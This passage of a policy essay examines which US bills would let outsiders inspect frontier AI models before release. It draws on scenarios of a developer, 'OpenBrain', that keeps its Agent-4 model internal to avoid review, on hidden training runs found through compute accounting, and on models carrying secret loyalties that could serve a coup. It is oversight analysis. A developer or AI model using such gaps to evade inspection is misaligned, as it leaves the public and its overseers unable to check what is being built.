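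Both sets of critics can be right, because a government can have the power to damage a company it dislikes and still be unable to find out what that company is training. This power also gives companies a reason to please the President. The Brennan Center notes that some developers made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. A clear law would limit both problems, since it could require inspections and restrict when officials may interfere.

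### Who could inspect a model before release

None of these federal measures gives an outside body the right to examine an internal model while the developer is still training it. Several bills would go further, but they differ in what they cover.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million to train, a company offers it to others, and it brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The bill would not cover Agent-2 or Agent-4, because OpenBrain sells neither. It also excludes incidents during structured testing, although its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed a breach that began in such a test.

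According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the American AI Security Act would make NSA review compulsory and require developers to hand over information about a model's training. The review would come before a model's first release, or before deployment after a major change. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If "deployment" means only use by outsiders, OpenBrain could keep Agent-4 inside the company and never submit it.

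A planned revision of the FRONTIER Act comes closest to what the scenarios would require. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan wants to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement. These rules would cover a company's internal research, which is where OpenBrain gains its lead. By late November, Trahan had published a summary of the revision but not its text, and her Republican co-author had not accepted the changes. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects pressure for new laws but considers their scope and timing uncertain while power is split between the parties.

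An inspector would need more than a copy of the newest model. One useful check is to compare the developer's total computing power with its declared uses. If a company has a million chips and records 600,000 as serving customers and 250,000 as working on declared models, the inspector can ask what the other 150,000 are doing. This could reveal a secret training run without relying on a whistleblower. To look for a secret loyalty, the inspector would also need the training instructions, earlier versions of the model, and logs of who changed what.

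The Accord's first audits will give some evidence of what companies will allow. If auditors can examine models a company doesn't plan to sell and report their findings to the government, voluntary oversight will go further than the June order did. If they see only products and report only to the board, the government will know little more about internal leads than it did in September.

It also matters who reads the inspector's report. An inspector who answers only to the President might catch Kastner's chief executive, but would also tell a President planning a coup which company had the most useful AI, while Congress and the courts knew nothing about it.
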